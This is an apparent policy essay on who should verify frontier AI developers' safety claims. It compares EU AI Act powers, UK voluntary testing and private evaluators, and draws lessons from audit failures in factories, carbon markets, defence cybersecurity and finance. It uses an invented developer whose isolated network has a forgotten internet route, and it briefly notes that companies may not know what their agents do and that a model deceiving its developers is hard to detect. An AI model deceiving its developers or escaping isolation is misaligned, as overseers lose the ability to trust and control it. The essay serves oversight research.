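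| If the company refuses | METR can say so publicly | Fines, limits on sale of the model | Police help, fines |
| Duration | Until the agreement ends | As long as the evaluation needs | As long as the inspection needs |

The right of entry also applies only within the EU, and the largest American developers do most of their work elsewhere. If Larkfield had a sales office in Dublin and its computers in Texas, the inspector could enter the Dublin office and examine the data available there, but could not enter the Texas data centre. The Commission could order access to the infrastructure that hosts a particular model, but the order might not cover every other place where Larkfield runs models. Even with these powers, inspectors might be unable to check the isolation claim fully.

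The penalties under the EU AI Act are much heavier than anything in a contract. The maximum fine for a model developer is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. In urgent cases, if the Commission finds an apparent breach of the Act and a risk of serious damage, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings.

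### How Brussels has used its powers

So far the Commission appears to have used only the mildest of these powers, requests for information. It sent the first formal requests on 29 August according to Mondaq, or 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. One set covered security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

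On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents, including how many had occurred and which had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission asked because it lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press, even though the companies do report incidents (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing.

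Her account suggests that legal powers alone may not solve the problem. After the July breaches, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) wrote that the public knew about them only because the companies had chosen to disclose them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them. Months later, a regulator that could demand almost any record still didn't know how many incidents there had been. An inspector has to know what to ask for, which is an argument for having someone inside the company. The AI Office's whistleblower tool, described in the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, may help, since the Larkfield engineer could use it to report the internet route.

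*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers also disagree about how far the Act applies to these incidents. The Act defines a provider as someone who places a model or system on the market, so unreleased models are a likely point of dispute.

The Commission's restraint is partly deliberate. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission calls technical dialogues with developers its "first tool of choice" and keeps formal powers for cases where the dialogues fail. Critics want it to move faster. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises an open letter from several civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers. The signatories point out that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build the capacity to verify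 claims about computing use and test results. The Commission has started on part of this by building secure environments in which to test models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

### The United Kingdom's tests by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute is a government body, but no statute lets it demand access to a model. It tests models that developers agree to share, often before release. A developer may be more willing to show an unfinished model to such an institute than to a regulator, because a bad result can't lead directly to a fine. The institute was also able to begin work without waiting for Parliament to pass a law.

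The institute's access, though, is closer to METR's than to an inspectorate's. It can't examine a model that a developer withholds, arrive unannounced or order a repair. Taxpayer funding largely spares it the problem with fees that Scholl describes, but it still has a reason to stay on good terms with developers. The United States may settle on the same arrangement. A June bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would have the federal AI centre evaluate models through voluntary agreements.

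### Whether governments can do the work

About 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety in mid-2026, according to Agence Europe. They must cover every developer on the European market, whereas METR and Apollo Research together have 12 people at only two companies. Christoph cites a recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

Higher pay would help, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that a House bill would let the American AI centre pay technical experts more than the usual government limits and give it $300 million over three years. The Commission can also appoint outside experts, but it must take into account any contract they have had with any AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. METR and Apollo both have such contracts, so the Commission may find it hardest to appoint the evaluators who know these companies best.

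A licensed market of private verifiers could probably grow faster than a government agency. A private firm can hire a researcher this month and charge the cost to a client, while an agency may have to wait for next year's budget. This is a good reason to use private verifiers for most of the work. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in July 2026, would do so for the largest developers.

Governments can also use their power for political ends. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, says the Commerce Department used export-control law to restrict access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of their hacking abilities. The restriction may have been justified, but a government could use the same power against a company that had annoyed it. An NSA review would be especially hard to challenge if the evidence were classified. The newsletter amuse on X warns that an assessor who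 gives no reasons "leaves no record that a court, a rival evaluator, or the public can test". EU law provides better protection. Before imposing a fine, the European Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply, and *Article 101* lets the Court of Justice cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Agencies can also grow too close to the companies they supervise, a familiar worry with bank, nuclear and aviation inspectors.

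Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues in passages that Scholl quotes that independent private organisations working to government standards could "insulate the facts" from the "coercive choices" of politics. A verifier would measure how well a model can hack, for example, and elected officials would decide what to do about it. An official who wanted to protect or punish the developer would then have to contend with a measurement that somebody else had made.

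Scholl calls this insulation "fanciful". He points out that evidence of vaccines' safety has not kept them out of politics, and that Freedman proposes nothing to prevent the same from happening to AI testing. Scholl is right that separating the two jobs can't make people accept a finding, and a government that licenses verifiers can also pressure them. But the vaccine example also supports Freedman a little, because researchers outside government can contradict an official who misstates the evidence. Scholl's argument is a good reason to have several independent sources of facts, but not to let developers choose and pay them.

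### How a mixed system could divide the work

Only a government can set binding rules, compel access when a company refuses it, fine a company or keep a model off the market. It is also the natural choice to run tests that need classified information. Private evaluators are better placed to stay for months, invent new tests and hear from staff about exceptions.

At Larkfield, an embedded evaluator might hear about the internet route over lunch and ask to see the live firewall rules. If Larkfield offered an exported copy instead, the evaluator would tell the inspectorate, which could demand the original. The law would also have to stop Larkfield from replacing the evaluator in retaliation, perhaps by requiring the inspectorate's consent to any replacement.

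Inspectors would still need enough expertise to recognise a bad private audit, and they could maintain that expertise by repeating a sample of the work themselves. Repeating a tenth of the yearly audit work at the six White House Accord companies would take about six full-time specialists, based on the rough estimate given earlier.

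## Does vetting certifiers keep out worthless certificates?

All four plans for AI audits have somebody vet the private auditors. Other industries have done this for years, but their vetted certifiers have still issued certificates that gave outsiders very little information. The details of each case show what the overseer had and had not examined.

### A certified factory in Karachi

On 11 September 2012 a fire killed more than 250 workers at Ali Enterprises, a garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan. Three weeks earlier the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, a voluntary standard for working conditions, including health and safety. Survivors described locked emergency exits and barred windows.

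On paper, the factory was subject to several layers of oversight. Social Accountability International (SAI), a New York nonprofit, wrote the standard. Its affiliate SAAS had accredited 21 certifiers, according to *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* (Zaheer, 2012). SAAS reviewed certifiers' documents, audited their offices and observed their auditors at work, much as accreditation bodies do under ISO's rules. One of the certifiers was RINA, an Italian company founded in 1861 to inspect ships.

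RINA never visited the factory, according to Pakistan Today's *Safety Last*, a reprint of a New York Times report. Its Pakistani partner, RI&CA, inspected the factory between 25 June and 5 July, and RINA issued the certificate on 20 August. RINA dealt with the local inspector by telephone or at meetings outside Pakistan. The accredited company therefore issued a certificate based on an inspection it had not seen. SAAS was even further removed from the inspection, and SAI's *Q & A* states that RINA informed it of the certificate the day after the fire.

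SAAS could have noticed warning signs without going to Karachi. RI&CA's inspections led to 118 certificates between 2007 and 2012, about five times as many per year as Bureau Veritas, a larger firm that awarded 46 in Pakistan over a period twice as long. Pakistan's commerce ministry also offered factories up to 400,000 rupees (about $4,100) towards the cost of an inspection, but paid only if the factory passed.

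Outsiders can't tell exactly what the auditors checked, because RINA has not released the audit report. IUF's *Social audits no substitute for strong unions and government regulation*, an editorial from an international union federation, says that the auditors spent four days at the plant and that the factory had registered only 250 workers with the authorities while employing up to a thousand. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit* adds that the auditor overlooked the need for a working fire alarm and enough usable exits. Both organisations were campaigning against this kind of audit.

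RINA (2018) replied that its two-stage audit was satisfactory, that the factory complied at the time, and that conditions must have changed in the two months before the fire. This is possible, since a door can be locked in a second. But Abdulrauf Shaikh, an inspector for a European clothing company, visited the same factory in 2010, 2011 and July 2012, and found a locked fire exit each time. His last visit came within weeks of RI&CA's. Perhaps the factory unlocked the exit for the certifier and then locked it again. If so, the auditors truthfully reported what they saw, but the certificate was still worthless to the people inside.

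SAI and SAAS then stopped RINA from issuing SA8000 certificates in Pakistan and ordered fire inspections at every certified factory there. According to RINA, SAAS also revised the standard, particularly on fire safety. In 2018, victims' families and several campaign groups filed a complaint with Italy's National Contact Point, the office that handles disputes under the OECD's guidelines for multinational companies. According to the OECD, RINA took part in mediation but refused to sign the resulting settlement. The Italy National Contact Point (2020) recommended a humanitarian gesture towards the families that would not imply liability, and more careful checks in high-risk countries. It could not publish the conciliator's report because RINA did not agree.

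ISO/IEC 42006, the newer standard for AI certifiers, would block part of this route because it forbids them to outsource audits. It would not stop a client from preparing for an announced visit. SAAS still has trouble with the certifiers it oversees. Twelve years after the fire, SAAS (2024) reported "a disturbing lack of care" among some certifiers taking over clients from a competitor, and urged them to at least search the internet for each client's public profile and legal status.

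### Suspensions in the carbon market

The United Nations saw much more of its certifiers' work. Under its Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a project that cut greenhouse gas emissions in a developing country could earn credits and sell them. The project's developer hired and paid a private certifier to judge whether the project qualified and later whether the cuts had happened. The certifier had to decide, among other things, whether the project was "additional", meaning that it would not have gone ahead without the credits. The CDM's Executive Board accredited the certifiers and regularly saw their work because it also ruled on the projects they approved.

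The board began sending teams to spot-check certifiers' offices. In early November 2008 a team visited the Oslo office of DNV, which had validated close to half of all registered projects, according to SWZ Maritime's *DNV’s CDM accreditation reinstated* (2009). The team sampled five projects and found no proof that the technical expert named in the file had contributed to the work. In three cases DNV could not show how it had chosen its own team. The CDM Executive Board's *List of non-conformities of DNV* also records that an unqualified person had approved one project and that DNV had not followed its own plan for internal audits. DNV objected that its procedures did not require some of these records. The board suspended DNV on 28 November, according to Opinion Dominion's *Offset disarray* (2008), which quotes a Nature News report.

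SGS, a British certifier, submitted several documents about one project that contradicted one another. The board did not think the contradiction had affected any credits, but it sent a team to SGS's office in Camberley. According to the CDM Executive Board's *SGS United Kingdom Ltd. Details of Non-Conformities and Identified Corrective Actions*, SGS's internal reviewers were failing to catch gaps in draft reports. SGS had also approved staff as experts in a technical field mainly because they had taken part in earlier audits, without requiring them to have worked in that field. The board suspended SGS in September 2009.

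The most serious finding was against the German certifier TÜV SÜD. Assessors who returned to check whether it had corrected earlier faults noticed that it had withdrawn a number of projects, and found that it had approved some of them despite its own doubts about whether they were additional. The CDM Executive Board's *TÜV SÜD Industrie Service GmbH Modalities of the Suspension* concludes that this cast doubt on TÜV SÜD's ability to give an opinion free of "undue pressure". TÜV SÜD also counted three months' work in a technical area as enough experience. In March 2010 the board suspended it and gave it six months to make corrections or lose its accreditation.

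These suspensions were real penalties, but they were short. The board reinstated DNV in February 2009, less than three months after suspending it. While suspended, DNV could continue existing work but could not submit projects for registration or request credits. By March 2010 the board had reinstated SGS too, according to Eco-Business' *U.N. panel suspends two more carbon emissions auditors*. Keeping DNV out for long would have been difficult because it handled nearly half the market. A government with three licensed AI verifiers would face the same problem.

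The suspended firms rewrote procedures, retrained staff and tightened their internal reviews. The board adopted a manual for certifiers and began tracking how often it had to correct or reject the projects each one approved. *2010 Rating of Designated Operational Entities (DOEs)*, a report for WWF by Schneider and Mohr (2010), found that the results had not yet improved, based on 915 projects that certifiers had approved and the board had decided on between April 2008 and March 2010.

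| Board's decision on projects that certifiers had approved | 2009 rating | 2010 rating |
|---|---|---|
| Registered automatically | 41% | 36% |
| Registered after corrections | 51% | 57% |
| Rejected | 6% | 7% |

The figures show that a company could pass an accreditation body's checks and still produce work that the same body usually sent back. They can't show that the suspensions failed. Schneider and Mohr note that the board, which issued new guidance during the period, may have become stricter. Much of their sample dates from before SGS and TÜV SÜD were suspended, so those firms had hardly had time to improve.

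Certifiers' results in office checks also only partly matched their results on projects. TÜV NORD had the best score of the five certifiers Schneider and Mohr rated, and it passed a spot check like the one TÜV SÜD failed. But BVC, which scored worst, was not among the four firms the board had suspended by May 2010. Schneider and Mohr called the board's new tracking system far too tolerant, because a certifier could be wrong about additionality in 60% of its projects before the system triggered a spot check.

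### Cybersecurity assessors for the Pentagon

The US Defense Department vets its private assessors before they start work. Under its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, many contractors that handle sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical data on weapons, must pass an assessment against 110 security requirements before they can win a contract. A nonprofit, the Cyber AB, authorises the private firms that do these assessments. To be authorised, a firm must meet 12 requirements, including background checks, insurance, a signed code of conduct and qualified staff.

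In DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third‑Party Organizations* (2025), the department's inspector general checked the files of 11 of the 48 firms authorised by September 2023. The sample was not random, so its failure rates may not hold for the other 37. In the 11 files, the inspector general found that the Cyber AB had:

- kept no signed agreement or code of conduct for two firms
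- authorised four firms without verifying that the person in charge of quality control held the required certificate
- failed to verify properly, at all 11, that the key staff worked there

When a firm listed an assessor as an employee, the Cyber AB asked for the person's business email address and accepted it as proof of employment if it followed the firm's usual format. But an email account can stay active for years after its owner leaves the firm, if nobody deletes it, and it does not show whether the owner will lead an assessment. The Cyber AB's chief executive said the missing agreements might have been lost when the organization changed computer systems. He also said the organization had not strictly enforced the certificate rule because it did not think quality-control leads needed technical skills.

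One part of the vetting was much more demanding. A Defense Department team gives every candidate firm the same 110-point assessment that the firm will later carry out on others. The inspector general's staff sat in on three of these assessments and, in two, disagreed with the team about a requirement to disable unused accounts. Both candidates would have failed under the inspector general's reading of the rule. The department accepted the criticism in one case. In the other, it replied that the candidate's cloud service did not allow shared accounts, so there was nothing to disable. Even so, the assessment tested what each candidate's systems did, while the Cyber AB's staff check tested only an email format. A similar rule for AI auditors would make sense, because an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets ought to be able to pass a security audit itself.

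The inspector general recommended that the department check the authorisations itself. Officials replied that they would rely on the Cyber AB's duty to comply with ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for accreditation bodies, which includes a peer review. The inspector general did not accept this, because two government offices also take part in the process and the standard covers only the Cyber AB. The Cyber AB also had until at least December 2026 to comply, and was authorising firms in the meantime. The inspector general still lists at least one recommendation as open, on checking the quality-control leads' certificates.

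None of this proves that an unqualified firm certified an insecure contractor. The inspector general examined how firms were authorised before the programme took effect, not the assessments they later carried out. Mondaq's *More CMMC Concerns Highlighted in the New GAO Report* reports that 92 firms were authorised by December 2025 and that the department had not documented how it would deal with a shortage of assessors.

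### Audits with little or no vetting

New York City's Local Law 144 requires bias audits of software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote, but nobody vets the auditors. Employers must commission an independent audit every year, publish it and tell candidates that they use the software, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. The city's consumer and worker protection department enforces the law but does not license or accredit auditors.

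New York State's comptroller examined that enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", as quoted in DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff reviewed the same number of companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The comparison is about employers and the city's own reviewers, so it is weak evidence about the quality of the bias audits. But both teams had the same law and the same kind of evidence, so the gap suggests more generally that a low count of violations may only mean that nobody looked hard.

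The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. No public body accredits these auditors for the task. The companies themselves must verify that their auditor is capable and independent. EU Reporter's *Commission adopts rules on independent audits under the Digital Services Act* summarises the steps they must follow. Someone who believes in outside vetting would expect auditors chosen this way to write flattering reports.

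The first audit reports under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) came out in late 2024. Auditors assessed 19 services against 178 obligations, according to Deloitte's *Spotlight on Year 1 DSA Audit Outcomes*. Compact's *From regulation to reality* reports that 18 of the 19 received an adverse or qualified opinion, meaning the auditor found the service non-compliant or had significant reservations. KPMG, one of the auditors, employs the people who wrote that article, but the reports are public and anybody can check the count. Three large accounting firms, EY, Deloitte and KPMG, did 17 of the 19 audits (DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025)). These firms had some vetting, since they have reputations to lose and answer to regulators for their financial audits. They also knew that the European Commission would read the results.

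The reports were weakest where auditors had to use judgment. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) describes auditors who seemed reluctant to interpret the law or to properly assess risks to society, such as those from systems that recommend posts. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared how auditors of eight platforms checked the rule that influencers must be able to label paid content. The auditors understood the duty differently and tested it with very different rigour, yet all eight platforms passed, so the verdicts don't show which checks were thorough. Accreditation alone would not have fixed this, because these auditors, like frontier AI auditors, had no shared account of what to test.

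In March 2026, an anonymous whistleblower made a more extreme accusation. The post *Delve*, by deepdelver, claims that Delve, a start-up that automates compliance paperwork, fabricated evidence for security certificates and sent customers to audit firms that approved the reports without real testing. Delve denied the accusations, saying that independent auditors issue the final reports. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) treats the claims as unproven and warns that companies that relied on the certificates could be liable if the claims are true. So far, the case shows only that such a fraud is conceivable. Software can now write a plausible set of policies, logs and minutes for a few dollars, so an auditor who reads only documents is easier to fool than in 2012.

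### What researchers have measured

Disasters and scandals are a poor guide to how well a system usually works, because certified factories that operate safely get little coverage. Studies of whole populations avoid this problem, but none of them tests accreditation of AI auditors, and some test something rather different.

The largest study comes from medicine. To treat patients under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, American hospitals can either be accredited by a private organisation that the federal government has approved or be inspected by a state agency. *Association between patient outcomes and accreditation in US hospitals* (Lam and colleagues, 2018) compared 3,337 accredited hospitals with 1,063 state-inspected ones, using records of about 4.2 million patients aged 65 or over.

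| Outcome | Accredited privately | Inspected by the state |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths within 30 days, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths within 30 days, surgery | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions within 30 days, surgery | 15.9% | 15.6% |
| Patients' overall rating, out of 5 | 3.2 | 3.4 |

Death rates from medical conditions differed by four patients per thousand, which did not meet the statistical threshold the researchers had set in advance. The difference in readmissions did meet it, but patients rated the state-inspected hospitals slightly higher. Hospitals also choose between accreditation and state inspection, and the two groups differ in size and location, so even the readmissions result may not be due to accreditation.

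"Accreditation" here means approval of a hospital, which corresponds to certifying an AI developer, not to vetting its auditor. Somebody checked every hospital in the study, so it can't show that checking is useless. It is better evidence on the choice between private certifiers and government inspectors, which seems to have made little difference to patients here.

In *Decoupling of Standard Implementation from Certification*, Aravind and Christmann (2011) studied facilities certified under ISO 14001, a management-system standard for environmental protection that works much as ISO/IEC 42001 does for AI. All the facilities held the same certificate, but some had built the required procedures into their daily work while others had done so only superficially. The facilities that implemented the standard well had better environmental performance than those that implemented it poorly.

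This is close to a direct measurement of paper certification. A customer who saw only the certificate could not have told the two kinds of facility apart. The study did not compare accredited certifiers with unaccredited ones, so vetting might have kept out even worse cases. But ISO 14001 has a mature accreditation system, and certified facilities evidently still did not all implement the standard equally well. Some managers may have implemented it well because they already cared about pollution, in which case the standard had less effect than it appears.

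### How the PCAOB inspects auditors

The best evidence that vetting can improve audits comes from finance. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in 2002 to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Every year it inspects the firms with more than 100 such clients, and it inspects the others at least once every three years.

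The PCAOB's inspectors check a firm's general procedures but focus mostly on particular audits it has completed. They choose many of these because something about the client looks risky, and others at random. They read the working papers and question the people who did the audit. If a company reported that customers owed it $80 million, for example, the inspectors would want to see how the auditor confirmed this. If the auditor had simply accepted the company's own list, they would record a deficiency. They do not redo the audit, so a deficiency means that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion, not necessarily that the accounts were wrong.

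The board publishes these deficiencies without naming the client. It keeps criticism of the firm's wider quality control confidential for a year, then publishes it if the firm hasn't fixed the problem. It can also fine firms and bar individuals. Inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because inspectors choose audits that are likely to have problems. Still, a large share of the sampled audits lacked enough evidence to support their conclusions, even though the firms were licensed, experienced and knew they might be inspected.

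It is harder to establish whether inspection makes audits better, because almost every auditor in the system is subject to it. Some foreign auditors are an exception. They have to register with the PCAOB because their clients list shares in the United States, but their governments refused to let its inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared these auditors with auditors the PCAOB could inspect. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in a client's financial controls. Their clients also showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits.

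All three measures suggest that auditors in countries that admit foreign inspectors are more willing to give clients bad news. Those countries may differ in other ways that could explain the result, such as how strictly they enforce their own laws. The measures are also indirect, since an auditor can issue an unnecessary warning. But the study tests almost exactly the question at issue, and I know of no comparable result for ISO-style accreditation.

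The second test was in China, whose government for years did not let the PCAOB fully inspect audit firms in the mainland and Hong Kong. In 2020 Congress passed a law that threatened to ban trading in the shares of companies whose auditors the PCAOB could not fully inspect. The PCAOB and Chinese authorities signed an agreement in August 2022, and more than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. They reviewed eight audits and found serious deficiencies in seven. In December the board announced that it had full access for the first time.

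Eight audits are too few for a reliable rate, and first inspections in other countries have often gone badly too. Both firms belonged to global networks with manuals, training and internal reviews, and both had registered with the PCAOB years before, but registration had evidently not been enough. Inspectors got access only because of a credible threat to the clients' share listings, and they then found the problems in a few weeks.

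The PCAOB is less secure than its record might suggest. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished it and moved its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal markets regulator. The Senate dropped the provision after its parliamentarian ruled that it did not belong in a budget bill. The SEC's chairman then asked the head of the PCAOB to resign, and she left in July. The SEC appoints the board's members and approves its budget, so a government that disliked inspections could weaken them without a new law. A body that inspected AI auditors would be exposed to similar pressure.

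### Which kinds of vetting found anything

When done properly, checks on an auditor's credentials and paperwork mostly found missing credentials and paperwork. These checks are cheap and worth having, since a firm that can't show who works for it probably shouldn't be conducting audits. But SAAS had vetted RINA in this way, and RINA still issued a worthless certificate in Karachi.

Overseers learned much more when they read the files of finished audits. The CDM's assessors caught TÜV SÜD approving projects it had doubts about, and the PCAOB's inspectors found audit opinions that lacked sufficient evidence. Comparing an auditor's results with someone else's also works. The CDM board could do this because it ruled on each project itself, and SAAS could have done it by asking why one small firm passed so many factories.

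Accreditation assessors also look at some past audit files, so accreditation bodies and the PCAOB may differ mainly in how much file review they do. An accreditation body may read a handful of files in a visit that also covers training, insurance and complaints, while the PCAOB spends most of its time on files. An accreditation body for AI auditors could spend more of its time on files, as the PCAOB does, without waiting for a new international standard.

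An overseer would need the auditors' working papers, though, and confidentiality terms like those at Anthropic and OpenAI might prevent that. If Larkfield, the invented developer with the forgotten internet route, had a similar contract, the overseer could read the auditor's report on Larkfield's network but not the firewall rules the auditor relied on, so it could judge only how the report was written. Contracts would have to give the overseer access to the working papers, perhaps on the developer's premises.

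### A study that would settle the question

Nobody has measured whether vetting improves audits of AI developers, but measuring it would not be especially difficult. Before an audit, a developer could plant harmless faults in its systems, such as a route from an isolated network to a decoy server or a few unapproved logins to an unreleased model. Only one or two executives and the researchers running the study would know about them. The researchers would count how many of the faults the auditors found.

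To test PCAOB-style inspection, the researchers would randomly choose half of the audit teams before each audit and tell them that an overseer was certain to examine their file afterwards. They would tell the other half that no one would. If the teams expecting inspection found 70% of the planted faults and the others found 50%, the study would need roughly 95 faults in each group to detect the difference reliably. With two audits a year at each of the six companies that signed the White House Accord, and five planted faults per audit, that would take a little over three years. It would probably take longer, because a careless team is likely to miss several faults in the same audit.

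Testing accreditation needs a different design because the best auditors may be the first to apply. If more firms applied than an accreditation body could handle, it could choose the first group at random and leave the others on a waiting list for a year. Both groups would then audit copies of the same invented company's systems. This would be much faster than waiting for real audits, and forty firms could take part in a month. But nobody would be paying the auditors to be lenient, so the exercise would test their skill much better than their honesty.

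Researchers should also count false alarms, because an auditor who flags everything would find every planted fault, and record how often an auditor admitted it could not check something. The study would work best for faults that somebody can plant and later identify with certainty. It would be a much weaker test of whether an auditor can tell that a model is deceiving its developers, since nobody yet knows how to plant that fault convincingly and be sure of the right answer.

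## Does it matter more who chooses and pays the auditor?

A competent auditor may still understate problems in its report, because the company it audits decides whether to hire it again. If that is the main problem, better vetting will do little, and reformers should change how auditors are chosen and paid. Economists have tested a similar change in audits of factories in India.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

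Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's pollution regulator. Each factory hired and paid a private audit firm. The firm's staff were supposed to visit for about a day in each of three seasons and measure the pollution in the factory's air and waste water.

Gujarat already vetted these auditors. Audit team members needed degrees in relevant subjects, and the regulator recertified each team every two years. A firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify any auditor that filed false reports. Even so, the regulator, the auditors and the factories all told the economists that the audits were unreliable. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000,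 so some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that they ran with the regulator from 2009. It covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the others, the researchers made four changes:

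- A lottery assigned each factory an auditor, which the factory had to use.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, typically ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, the fee depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the repeat readings. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

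The researchers also sent the colleges to some factories under the old system, where auditors had no reason to expect a repeat check. The auditors had reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the colleges found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, which is where someone would put an invented figure to protect a client without attracting attention.

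| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Repeat particulate readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | about 5% |

The new system therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the second year, 15 firms worked under both systems. Readings from the same firm were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at factories under the new system, so the drop was not simply a result of better auditors volunteering for it.

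About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the factories. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of this gap, and capping the highest 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution and at the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

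The regulator's penalty practices probably explain this pattern. When its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases when a factory was less than 50% over the limit. Honest audits made factories cut pollution where they expected a severe penalty. An honest audit under the White House Accord, which has no penalties, might therefore change a developer's behaviour much less.

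### Why the four changes are hard to separate

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes together and had too few factories to test each one separately. They also expected some of the changes to fail if introduced alone. If factories could still choose their auditors, lenient auditors would still get the most customers, even with a higher fee. Auditors who got their clients by lottery might still skip the measurements if the fee didn't cover them, or take a bribe if nobody repeated their work.

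At the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. Auditors who had recently had a reading repeated also became more accurate at their old-system clients, perhaps because they now expected checks there too. Both findings suggest that checking the work mattered a good deal, but neither comes from random assignment, so something else could have caused them.

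The experiment is therefore strong evidence that certifying auditors was not enough in Gujarat. It is weaker evidence that choice and payment matter more than oversight, because the repeat readings were also a demanding form of oversight. The colleges went back and measured the pollution again, while the PCAOB only reads the files of finished audits.

Some of this would transfer poorly to AI. Anyone with the right equipment can repeat a pollution reading, but two competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model tried to deceive its developer. AI evaluators also need weeks to learn a developer's systems, so reassigning evaluators by lottery every year would waste much of their time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when auditors have a lot to learn about a client. They also warn that the effect could fade after two years if the people who repeat the readings begin to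 collude with the auditors.

### What auditors find in supplier factories

Many clothing and electronics brands send auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. Sometimes the brand pays for the audit and sometimes the supplier does, so researchers can compare the results. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) makes this comparison using audit records. According to the published summary, the records cover nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers worldwide.

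Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when someone on the team had visited that supplier before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

The result on payment agrees with the Gujarat result, but nobody assigned the payers at random. A supplier that pays for its own audit may be better run, or may have bought the audit to show off a factory it knows is in good order. The result on repeat visits is just as ambiguous, since a factory may have fixed what the auditors found last time, or the auditors may have become friendlier with its managers. A report that lists more violations is also not always more accurate, because a strict auditor can be wrong.

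The result on training supports the case for accreditation. It suggests that unskilled auditors miss problems no matter who pays them, so a state that took over payment but ignored qualifications could end up with honest auditors who find very little.

### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit rating agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay. In the years before the 2008 crash, banks bundled loans into securities and paid the agencies to rate them. If an analyst thought a bundle did not deserve AAA, the safest grade, the bank could take it to a more compliant agency, as Scholl recounts. The US government officially recognized the agencies, but that did not prevent this practice.

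Two 2011 studies that Duflo and colleagues cite make it hard to attribute the rating agencies' errors entirely to an honest mistake about house prices, which many banks made too. Griffin and Tang found that, within a single agency, the team that monitored existing ratings judged bundles of debt more accurately than the team closer to the business side. The gap between the two teams' judgments also predicted which ratings the agency would later downgrade. Strobl and Xia compared an agency paid by the companies it rated with one paid by investors. The two agencies' ratings differed more when the company-paid agency had more business at stake, which a difference in method alone would not explain.

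The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded in 2011 that the credit rating agencies' failures were essential to the financial crisis. The Federal Court of Australia found in 2012 that Standard & Poor's had misled investors in one complex financial product. In 2015 the company paid $1.375 billion to settle claims by the US government and a number of states over its ratings, without a finding that it had broken the law. People still dispute how much of the damage came from the way banks paid for ratings and how much from bad models.

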